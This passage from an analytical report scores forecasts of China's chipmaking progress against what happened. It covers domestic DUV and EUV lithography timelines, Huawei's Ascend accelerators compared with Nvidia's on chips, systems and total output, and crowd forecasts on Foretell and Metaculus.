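A month later, Aishengna was reported to have made a handful of 28 nm machines that still needed testing. This did not refute the forecast, which was about large-scale production of 7 nm chips. The AI Futures Project had also allowed for a machine like this one. It expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 model to resemble the NXT:1950i and still be some way from high-volume 7 nm production. Some journalists nevertheless thought the news had refuted the forecast. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, pointed out that the forecast was "barely a month old", but its headline is wrong, since the forecast's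 earliest date was 2032.

The model also has weaknesses. ASML is almost the only precedent, so the two methods agree partly because they draw on the same history. The start dates are debatable too, because SMEE's 2002 programme failed and the government launched a new one in 2008. Counting from 2008 moves the earliest DUV date from 2032 to 2038.

The 2033 date has a different problem, because it counts the years until ASML produced a suitable machine rather than until TSMC used one for 7 nm production. This may make little difference, since TSMC had to develop a 7 nm process for the machine, while SMIC already runs one on its ASML machines and would mainly have to adapt it.

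The EUV comparison seems to overstate China's progress. ASML sent its 2006 machines to customers, while the Shenzhen prototype had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to that prototype, the same formula gives 2025 + 19 = 2044.

### Can a follower go faster?

China might need less time than ASML did because it can copy machines that ASML had to invent. For example, ASML tried liquid xenon in its EUV light source before settling on tin droplets, and China can skip that step. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China isn't "starting from zero" now that commercial EUV exists.

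SMEE's history suggests that knowing a technology works isn't enough to build it. SMEE has known that immersion lithography works since ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004. TrendForce (2025) argues that the real barrier is ASML's network of suppliers and the data it gets from machines in high-volume use, which no one can copy from a finished machine.

But for most of those years SMEE had no serious customer, because Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use a domestic lithography machine. The controls have changed that. Since the end of 2025 Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT kept testing Chinese equipment even after it significantly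 reduced their yields. They also share data from their foreign machines to help local toolmakers tune their own. SMEE's slow progress before 2020, the basis for both industry-level DUV dates, is therefore a poor guide to what China can do now.

ASML's pace may also mislead, in the opposite direction from SMEE's. Its customers wanted machines for 7 nm production only in the mid-2010s, after working through several earlier nodes. Part of the 30 years therefore reflects when chipmakers needed the machines rather than how hard the machines were to build. A country that wants 7 nm production immediately can aim for it directly.

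Hiring has clearly helped. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, whom the project recruited under false names. China's wider campaign to attract chip experts offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. This weakens Khan's argument from the labour shortage. Hiring has limits, though, because nobody at ASML knows how to build the whole machine. Fouquet told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work, and much of the knowledge belongs to suppliers such as Zeiss.

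Buying parts is quicker than hiring, but it helps less with volume production. The Shenzhen team salvaged components from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries, while about 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt parts from DUV and EUV machines. These methods are sensible for building one prototype, but they can't easily supply the 100 machines a year that the AI Futures Project thinks China could need. Chinese suppliers are also far behind in less visible areas. For example, they make under 1% of the photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) used in China's DUV lithography.

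AI tools are the hardest of these factors to estimate, because ASML had nothing like them in the 2010s. An EUV machine depends on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. More capable systems could improve simulations or help engineers learn more from each experiment. Engineers would still have to spend months making the mirrors and run wafers through real machines to find faults. The AI Futures Project makes no numerical adjustment for AI and treats it as a large source of uncertainty.

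Some differences from ASML's situation would slow China down. ASML developed EUV with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the world's best chipmakers, which also invested in the company to keep the work going. SMIC has less experience, and its lower yields make it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. Controls on other equipment could also leave SMIC without the tools to test an EUV machine properly at 5 nm.

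To reach commercial 7 nm production with its own DUV machines by 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML eight to eleven, which is 1.6 to 2.2 times ASML's pace. For EUV, it would have to do in five years what took ASML 12 to 14, or 2.4 to 2.8 times ASML's pace. The DUV pace isn't absurd, since SMIC got from 14 nm to 7 nm faster than TSMC or Samsung had, but SMIC did so with finished machines it had bought. China's advantages as a follower probably justify moving the DUV forecast from 2035 to the early 2030s, but they don't make commercial EUV by 2030 plausible.

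Leading academics and executives in China's chip industry seem to expect something similar for DUV. In an article on goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, they suggested stable production at 14 nm on Chinese equipment, and only trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line.

### UBS and other faster forecasts

In September 2026, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS predicted that China would reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, and was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS put China about where ASML was in 2004. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* explains that UBS based the comparison on patents for light sources and lasers. This is a weak basis for judging a whole machine,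 because patents measure research activity better than they measure working products, and these patents don't cover the lenses and mirrors, where China has some of its worst problems.

UBS and the AI Futures Project nearly agree on when China would build its own EUV machines. ASML's EUV machines went into mass production about 15 years after 2004, and the same interval counted from 2026 ends in about 2041.

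UBS's DUV forecast looks several years more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's, probably because the two describe different machines. UBS's prediction, as reported, doesn't mention 7 nm. ASML took about five years to get from its first immersion machine in 2004 to the NXT:1950i, which fits UBS's range if the bank means a machine for 28 nm chips. For a machine capable of 7 nm, UBS's starting point gives a later date than the AI Futures Project's. ASML took 11 years from 2004 to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC was using immersion machines for 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would get there in 2037 to 2040.

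Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was bolder in March 2026, predicting fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The EUV prediction is easier to fulfil than it sounds, because ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019. The DUV prediction is stricter than UBS's forecast in one respect, since a machine with a Zeiss lens or a Japanese light source wouldn't count. If Chinese factories are printing 28 nm chips in volume on Aishengna's machines by 2029, UBS will be right, Patel's DUV prediction will depend on where the parts came from, and the AI Futures Project's dates for 7 nm will still be unresolved.

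## AI accelerators: forecasts of performance and output

American officials aimed the controls of October 2022 mainly at AI chips, so forecasters also tried to predict when China would make accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. Few of them specified what "compete" meant. It can mean that:

- a Chinese chip is about as fast as Nvidia's best chip of the same year;
- a large Chinese system, which may contain thousands of slower chips, is about as fast as Nvidia's;
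- Chinese factories make about as much computing power in a year, counting every chip.

In 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, trailed Nvidia's B300 chip by a factor of about seven on the first measure. It claimed to be well ahead on the second, but trailed Nvidia by a factor of about 25 on the third.

### What forecasters predicted, 2020 to 2024

Gullett and Bleykhman (2020) wrote an early assessment, *China's Bid To Lead Artificial Intelligence Chip Development within the Decade*, at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory. They found Chinese AI chips competitive only in niches such as phones, and couldn't identify any AI chip made in China. They doubted that China could meet its official goal of leading the field by 2030, because its chipmakers had too few customers to pay for the investment. They also quoted an industry official who thought copying an American chip was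 hopeless because its maker would be "already two generations ahead" by the time engineers had finished.

They were more hopeful about cheap chips specialised for one kind of task, which can perform well even when made with older processes. They thought China's market share could grow within a few years if its firms concentrated on these chips, and that brain-inspired designs might let Chinese companies contribute important innovations within five to ten years.

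Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote the best-known analysis of the October 2022 controls, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. He described a policy meant to block four routes to advanced AI chips at once: buying them, designing them with American software, making them with American equipment, and building that equipment from American parts. He explained these aims but put no date on the policy's effects, so his analysis can't be scored like the others.

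A year later Patel and colleagues concluded that the controls were failing. They predicted that within two years Huawei and several other Chinese companies would "easily" deliver chips in the class of Nvidia's A100, made on SMIC's 7 nm process, "at significant volumes". They expected that SMIC could also make large single-die AI chips by then, and considered chips better than Nvidia's H100 "well within sight". They added that the 30,000 wafers a month they forecast would be enough for more than 10 million H100-sized dies a year, even at a 50% yield.

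ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023), published the same day, agreed with the A100 forecast, provided the US didn't tighten its controls. But it expected Chinese chips to fall short of Nvidia's and Google's in capability and cost, and so much computing power to come online outside China that Chinese firms would struggle to compete on scale.

In December 2023, Grunewald and Phenicie wrote questions on Chinese AI chips for the forecasting platform Metaculus but made no forecast themselves. Their background research included a strong argument for optimism about China. Nvidia had estimated that, over ten years, smaller transistors made its chips only 2.5 times faster at running AI models, while better chip architecture, including the use of less precise numbers, made them 400 times faster. A designer limited to 7 nm could copy many of the architectural improvements. Chinese designers had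 also matched Nvidia's A100 in some respects with Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019 and the startup Biren's BR100, announced in 2022, but foreign foundries made both chips.

They also pointed to the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a problem that the more bullish forecasts neglected. The leading memory makers were South Korean and American. In 2022 China's best memory maker, CXMT, was making DDR4, a type of ordinary memory that others had first mass-produced in 2014.

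The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and the consultancy BCG published the last forecast from this period in May 2024. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* forecast that China would have about 2% of the world's manufacturing capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2032.

### Chip against chip

Most of the figures for Huawei's newer chips come from a roadmap in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), presented at the company's annual conference. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared these figures with Nvidia's. Halving the bits a chip uses for each number usually doubles its speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its data, often matters more than speed when a chatbot is writing an answer.

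| Chip | On sale | Peak speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 at 16 bits, 1.98 at 8 bits | about 3.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.78 at 16 bits | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 at 4 bits | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 4 |
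| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | 35 at 4 bits | 22 |
| Ascend 960 | planned for 2027 | 2 at 8 bits, 4 at 4 bits | about 8 |
| Ascend 970 | planned for 2028 | 4 at 8 bits, 8 at 4 bits | 14.4 |

The older 910B has one processor die, and the 910C has two. Half of the 910C's speed is 0.39, somewhat above the A100's 0.31 at 16 bits, so the 910B is roughly in the A100's class. The 910C's specifications look close to the H100's, but it performs about 60% as well in tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

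The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and predicted that the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. CFR used the measure in the US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. By this measure Huawei's new chip, the 950, is weaker than the 910C it replaces, scoring 8,000 against about 12,500. CFR thought this might mean that SMIC was struggling to make AI chips at scale.

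The comparison slightly understates the 950's performance, because the 950 supports an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C can't use. For work that needs only that precision, the 950 should be nearly 30% faster. But CFR's suspicion about manufacturing looks right. The 950's two dies are about 400 mm² each, compared with about 665 mm² for each of the 910C's two. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller dies because more of them would work. TSMC had reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

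Huawei has since brought part of its roadmap forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei said in September 2026 it would launch the 960DT, the training version of the 960, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 2025 roadmap had scheduled both for the fourth quarter of 2027, so the 960DT is now due three quarters early.

Epoch AI had estimated that Nvidia would be 17.5 times ahead in 2027, based on speeds of 35 for Rubin and 2 for the 950. If the 960DT arrives on time with a speed of 4, Rubin will be about nine times as fast. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* had forecast a larger gap, 26 times, between the chips that the two companies would release in 2027. It appears to assume that Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, would arrive that year and be about three times as fast as Rubin. Epoch AI now expects Rubin Ultra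 to arrive in 2028 and be at most twice as fast as Rubin.

Huawei may miss an announced launch date, and a launch can come well before volume production. But Huawei has a decent record with the previous generation. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned. According to WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026), Huawei's cloud business expected to offer the 950DT in August, ahead of the original fourth-quarter date.

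Even on the new schedule, Huawei would match the H100's 8-bit speed more than four years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. The 970, due in late 2028, would come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips twice by 2028, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and Nvidia is also using larger packages.

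Among the older forecasts, ChinaTalk's came closest on this measure. As it predicted, China got chips in the A100's class, but they fell well short of Nvidia's latest. Patel and colleagues were nearly right about the A100. The 950PR, which is about 1.6 times as powerful as the A100 by the measure in the export rules, entered mass production roughly half a year after their two-year forecast period ended. Both forecasts assumed that the US wouldn't tighten its rules, but it did so within weeks and again in 2024. China reached the A100's level despite the tighter rules, which makes the A100 forecast look better.

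Patel and colleagues were less accurate about large single-die chips, since Huawei moved away from that design. Their prediction that several Chinese companies would reach this level also took longer to come true. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) dates the start of the C600's mass production to May 2026. MetaX, which designed the chip, said it was made with an entirely domestic process.

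Gullett and Bleykhman's doubts that China would lead by 2030 have held up well. The official they quoted was also about right, since Nvidia's H100 is two generations old and still twice as fast as Huawei's 950. Huawei's roadmap does not include brain-inspired chips, which they mentioned as a possible shortcut.

### System against system

Huawei expected its chips to stay behind. Xu recalled telling the 2024 conference that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", and that Huawei would make up for this with larger systems. Patel and colleagues had similarly forecast in 2023 that optical links and advanced packaging would keep China competitive even if its factories never got past 7 nm or 5 nm.

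Huawei's first large system for linking its AI chips, the CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 of its 910C chips. It performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, around 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips from the same period. But SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it used 3.9 times as much power, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. This matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because China has plenty of electricity.

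The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect up to 8,192 chips. Xu claimed that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, a Rubin system planned for the second half of 2026. Nvidia has since renamed that system the NVL72, because it contains 72 packaged chips with two dies each. Huawei would therefore use about 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. By Xu's figures, each Nvidia chip would have about 17 times the computing power of a Huawei chip, a gap as large as the one in CFR's forecast.

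Adding up the speeds of thousands of chips also overstates what they can do together. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to every other chip at full speed. The CloudMatrix 384 can do the same, although its links have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's 8,192-chip SuperPoD can't. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, so data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Programmers therefore have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, which suits some AI models much better than others.

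Larger systems do have advantages. In a cluster of ordinary servers, chips can spend over 40% of the training time exchanging data, according to 杨's (2026) account of Huawei's 2026 keynote, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*. In Huawei's own simulations, 100,000 chips grouped into systems of about 4,000 did 2.75 times as much useful work as the same number in eight-chip servers. The simulations compared Huawei's systems with ordinary servers, not with Nvidia's racks. Epoch AI points out that Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth figures that outsiders would need to judge the largest SuperPoDs.

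Software is another weakness, because Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as Chinese companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips spend more time fixing its problems.

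By September 2026, Huawei was saying that the 950 SuperPoD was in large-scale commercial use. But the one it exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full size, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026). CFR calculated that, even on very generous assumptions about chip production, Huawei could build only about 600 full-size SuperPoDs by 2027, or under 5,000 CloudMatrix systems, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

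Patel and colleagues' forecast did best here, because Huawei is most competitive in large systems. Customers in China can buy a system with more raw computing power than a single Nvidia rack if they accept higher electricity bills and more difficult programming. Nobody has published results from real workloads showing that the system keeps its advantage despite these drawbacks.

### How many chips Huawei has made

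Huawei doesn't publish its production of Ascend chips. Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Year | Finished Ascend chips | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | US Department of Commerce, June 2025 |
| 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | SemiAnalysis, cited by CFR |
| 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by CFR |
| 2025 | 400,000, or 800,000 on aggressive assumptions | CFR, December 2025 |
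| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million on aggressive assumptions | CFR, December 2025 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, 2026 |

The official American estimate was the lowest. CFR says it covers all of China, while AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) attributes it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and applies it to Huawei alone. CFR included a deliberately extreme case of 800,000, twice the highest public figure, to show that Huawei would be far behind even then. A few months later, Epoch AI used 800,000 as its ordinary estimate.

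Estimates of Huawei's output in 2024 are harder to find. Epoch AI's accounts imply that it made about 910,000 Ascend chips from late 2024 to the end of 2025. If it made 800,000 of those in 2025, it made about 110,000 in the last part of 2024, but that doesn't give a total for the year.

A rough check against Huawei's announcements suggests that the official estimate of 200,000 Ascends a year was too low. In September 2025 Xu said that the company had deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix-type systems, which would contain about 115,000 910Cs at full size. According to 杨, the number had passed 1,000 a year later, or about 384,000 chips at full size. (Wallstreetcn reports that the 1,000 were Ascend 950 systems, but 杨's version looks more reliable because it follows the text of the speech and lists the two generations separately.) At 200,000 a year, Huawei would have made only about 350,000 Ascends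 of all kinds between January 2025 and September 2026. Some of the systems may be smaller than full size, but the count also leaves out the Ascends that Huawei sells in ordinary servers.

### Dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea

Huawei got around the 2020 ban on buying from TSMC by ordering dies through another company, which Epoch AI identifies as Sophgo. AI Frontiers estimated that Huawei obtained over 2 million chips this way, and CFR later estimated nearly 3 million dies, made in 2023 and 2024. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

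This supply could account for every Ascend that Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI's total for late 2024 and 2025 consists of about 300,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two, for a total of 1.52 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used 1.9 million dies, fewer than even the lower estimate of TSMC's deliveries. Huawei had used some of the TSMC dies earlier in 2024, and SMIC certainly made some dies too. But Ascend sales up to the end of 2025 provide almost no evidence of what SMIC could produce.

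The official estimate was too low for the number of chips Huawei finished in 2025, but it could have been about right, or even too high, for the number whose dies came from a Chinese factory.

Memory supplied the other half of the stockpile. Before the US restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C eight, and a fifth of the packages fail, so the number left at the start of 2026 was

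13 million × 0.8 − (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.8 million stacks.

That is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 for memory smuggled into China in 2025, but it calls this estimate highly speculative because it inferred the quantity from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors.

The stockpile also explains why SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 was so low. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have up to 1.5 million dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. There was enough memory for about three times that many chips, according to Epoch AI's figures.

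Huawei designed its 2026 chips around the shortage. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT can make in quantity. It has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells it mainly for reading a user's prompt, a stage that needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI breaks down its estimate for 2026 as follows:

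| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

### From wafers to finished chips

Suppose SMIC gives Huawei 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year. After losses at the edge, each wafer has room for about 80 dies for the 910C or 140 for the 950. The yield formula from the first section gives the share of dies that work. Each chip needs two working dies, and packaging succeeds about 80% of the time.

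The result depends mostly on the number of defects per square centimetre. Patel and colleagues' sources put it at 0.14 in 2023. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, which implies 0.26. If only half did, as CSIS's sources thought in 2023, the figure would be about 0.5. With 0.26, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, so Huawei would get

120,000 × 80 × 0.18 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 690,000 chips a year.

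| Defects per cm² | 910C dies that work | 910Cs a year | 950 dies that work | 950s a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 39% | 1.5 million | 57% | 3.8 million |
| 0.26 | 18% | 690,000 | 35% | 2.4 million |
| 0.5 | 4% | 140,000 | 14% | 910,000 |

The same wafers could thus produce between 140,000 and 1.5 million 910Cs, depending on which of the three defect rates is used, and each rate was at some point a reasonable guess about SMIC. The middle row fits the 20% yield that CSIS's sources gave for Huawei's AI chips. Designers can raise all these numbers by switching off faulty parts of a die, which matters most when yields are poor.

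The range is much narrower for the 950. Shrinking the dies from 665 to 400 mm² more than triples the number of chips per wafer in the middle row and increases it more than sixfold in the bottom row. Although the 950 is slower, Huawei gets more computing power from each wafer.

This calculation also shows why memory, rather than logic, limited Huawei in 2026. At 0.26 defects per cm², the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need only about 4,500 wafers a month. That is less than a quarter of the upper limit Nikkei's sources gave for all advanced chips in China.

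But the conclusion depends on which process the chips use. Epoch AI believes SMIC makes the 950 on N+3. If N+3 still had about 1.15 defects per cm², as the TD Cowen analyst believed in mid-2025, only 1% of the 950's dies would work, and Huawei would need around 160,000 wafers a month, which is impossible. So either N+3 has improved a great deal since then, Huawei can sell many partly faulty dies, or it makes far fewer 950s than Epoch AI thinks.

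Patel and colleagues' figure of 10 million large dies a year is similarly weak because it assumes a 50% yield. Their own defect density of 0.14 per cm² implies a yield of about 33% for an 8 cm² die, which would reduce the total to about 6.5 million. At 0.26 defects per cm², the total would be under 3 million. They presented the figure as what 30,000 wafers a month could support, and didn't predict that China would make that many AI dies.

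### Total computing power

To compare the two companies' output, Epoch AI converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its speed by the H100's. A 910C counts as 0.79 and a 950 as 0.505, so Huawei's output in 2026 is

430,000 × 0.79 + 1,070,000 × 0.505 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to about 23 million. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, and Epoch AI puts that figure at no more than 6% even at the top of the plausible range. The gap is narrower for customers who care mainly about memory bandwidth, because the 950DT may offer as much of it per dollar as the B300.

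CFR's forecasts of Huawei's output of computing power as a share of Nvidia's have done well so far. It predicted under 3% on its ordinary assumptions and about 4% in 2026 on its aggressive ones. CFR had a reason to make Huawei look weak, because it was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China, but its aggressive forecast is close to Epoch AI's current estimate.

More than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 total comes from chips with foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during the year. From 2027 Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate excludes the 950PR, which is half of Huawei's production in 2026. The 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM together come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's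 output, so the estimate may understate what China can produce with its own memory.

Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a tiny base. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. On these projections, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about three times to nine. More memory would help Huawei, but slower chips would then hold it back. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply couldn't keep up.

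Of the forecasts from before 2025, ChinaTalk's expectation that China would fall behind on scale was the most accurate. Patel and colleagues had good reasons to think that SMIC could make many wafers, but they assumed memory would not limit production because nobody was restricting the equipment to make it. The US restricted both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more of the equipment in December 2024. Their forecast assumed unchanged rules, but HBM would have been a bottleneck for Chinese factories even without the new restrictions, since CXMT was barely making any a year later. Huawei could, however, have kept buying it from South Korea.

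The Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG forecast that China will have 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity below 10 nm in 2032. The forecast can't be checked until then, but it already looks low if China gets anywhere near its reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month. That output would be 2% of capacity only if the world could make 5 million such wafers a month, about fifty times what TSMC reached at 7 nm. But the forecast measures factory capacity rather than AI chips and counts 7 nm and 2 nm wafers equally, so China could far exceed 2% and still make a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power.

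## Probabilities from forecasting platforms and expert panels

Most of the forecasters covered so far named a year, or said that something would or wouldn't happen, without giving odds. Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people and combine them into a crowd forecast. Probabilities allow a fairer test, since someone who gave the eventual outcome a 40% chance did better than someone who gave it 5%.

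CSET opened one of these platforms, Foretell, in 2020. It later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND, an American research organisation, has since closed the platform but keeps a public archive. According to CSET's *Future Indices*, Foretell's staff started with scenarios for how US-China tensions and the AI industry might develop over five years. They chose statistics that would give early signs of each scenario, asked the crowd to forecast them, and compared the forecasts with past trends. Foretell's early questions on Chinese chips were therefore about trade and revenue, and only indirectly about what China could make.

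### China's equipment imports in 2021

Between November 2020 and March 2021, 59 people forecast the value of China's 2021 chipmaking equipment imports in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020). The US added SMIC to its Entity List while the question was open. China imported between $40 billion and $50 billion of equipment in 2021. The crowd had given that range a 13% probability and lower figures an 82% probability.

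The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over all answers of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that puts 100% on a wrong answer scores 2.

| Imports in 2021 | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 billion | 7% | 0 | 0.005 |
| $20–30 billion | 37% | 0 | 0.137 |
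| $30–40 billion | 38% | 0 | 0.144 |
| $40–50 billion | 13% | 1 | 0.757 |
| Over $50 billion | 5% | 0 | 0.003 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.05 |

The crowd did worse than a forecast giving each answer 20%, which would have scored 0.80. The formula gives no credit for near misses because it ignores the order of the answers. Another version treats each boundary ($20 billion, $30 billion and so on) as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the four scores. The crowd also does worse on that version, scoring 0.44 against 0.30 for the equal-odds forecast.

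The crowd's low forecast of China's spending doesn't show that it misjudged the export controls. At about the same time, 63 people forecast what share of the five largest toolmakers' 2021 revenue would come from China, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020). The crowd's favourite answer, more than 25% and up to 30%, was right. The crowd had given it a 44% probability, for a Brier score of 0.43. If the crowd was right about China's share but too low on China's spending, it probably underestimated chipmakers' worldwide spending that year. The comparison is rough, because China also buys from smaller toolmakers and the revenue question stayed open seven weeks longer.

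### SMIC's revenue from 28 nm and smaller

In August and September 2021, 30 people forecast what share of SMIC's 2021 revenue would come from chips at 28 nm or smaller, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips* (2021). The actual share was 15.11%. The crowd had given a 67% probability to figures below 15%, 18% to the correct range of 15–20%, and 14% to anything higher.

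The crowd's forecast was again slightly too low. Its middle estimate was about 12.5%, and the outcome was about a tenth of a percentage point above the range it rated most likely, 12–15%. Its Brier score was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for equal odds on all 12 ranges.

SMIC's share reached 18.2% in the third quarter and 18.6% in the fourth, which implies 11% or 12% for the first half of the year. SMIC had already published its first-half results when the question opened, so the crowd in effect expected the second half to be much like the first. The background text repeated the prediction that SMEE would have a 28 nm lithography machine by the end of 2021. SMEE missed that date, but SMIC still increased its share by using imported machines.

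The result is weak evidence about 7 nm because the category covers everything at 28 nm and below, and the US was still allowing SMIC to buy equipment for 28 nm.

### Metaculus on 5, 3 and 2 nm

Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, opened its questions on Chinese AI chips in December 2023. Grunewald and Phenicie wrote background research for them. None of the deadlines in the table has passed, so the forecasts have no Brier scores yet, but several have changed a lot.

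| Event | October 2024 | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese volume production at 5 nm or below before 2030 | 98% | | 85% |
| The same at 3 nm or below | 81% | | 75% |
| The same at 2 nm or below | 28% | | 44% |
| A Chinese process with over 150 million transistors per mm² by 2027 | 70% | | 21% |
| A Chinese immersion DUV machine in volume production before 2028 | 68% | 80% | 37% (see below) |
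| A Chinese factory using EUV in volume production before 2033 | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| A Chinese firm marketing an EUV machine before 2033 | | 80–85% | 90% |

*Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at <N nm nodes*, posted by the user DerMannOhneEigenschaften, gives the October 2024 figures for the three nodes. The crowd was then almost certain that China would reach 5 nm, a few months after Huawei's Zhang Ping'an had said it wouldn't. The June 2026 figures appear beside Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*. By then Huawei phones with N+3 chips had been on sale for six months, but the 5 nm question was still open, so Metaculus had evidently not accepted N+3 as volume production at 5 nm.

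The forecast for transistor density fell much further, from 70% to 21%. The threshold of 150 million transistors per square millimetre is above the density of TSMC's first 5 nm process, at about 138 million, and well above N+3's 113 million. Some of the fall reflects the approaching deadline. A question about density is easier to settle than one about a label because a teardown can measure density, but even a density threshold now needs a rule for counting Huawei's stacked circuits.

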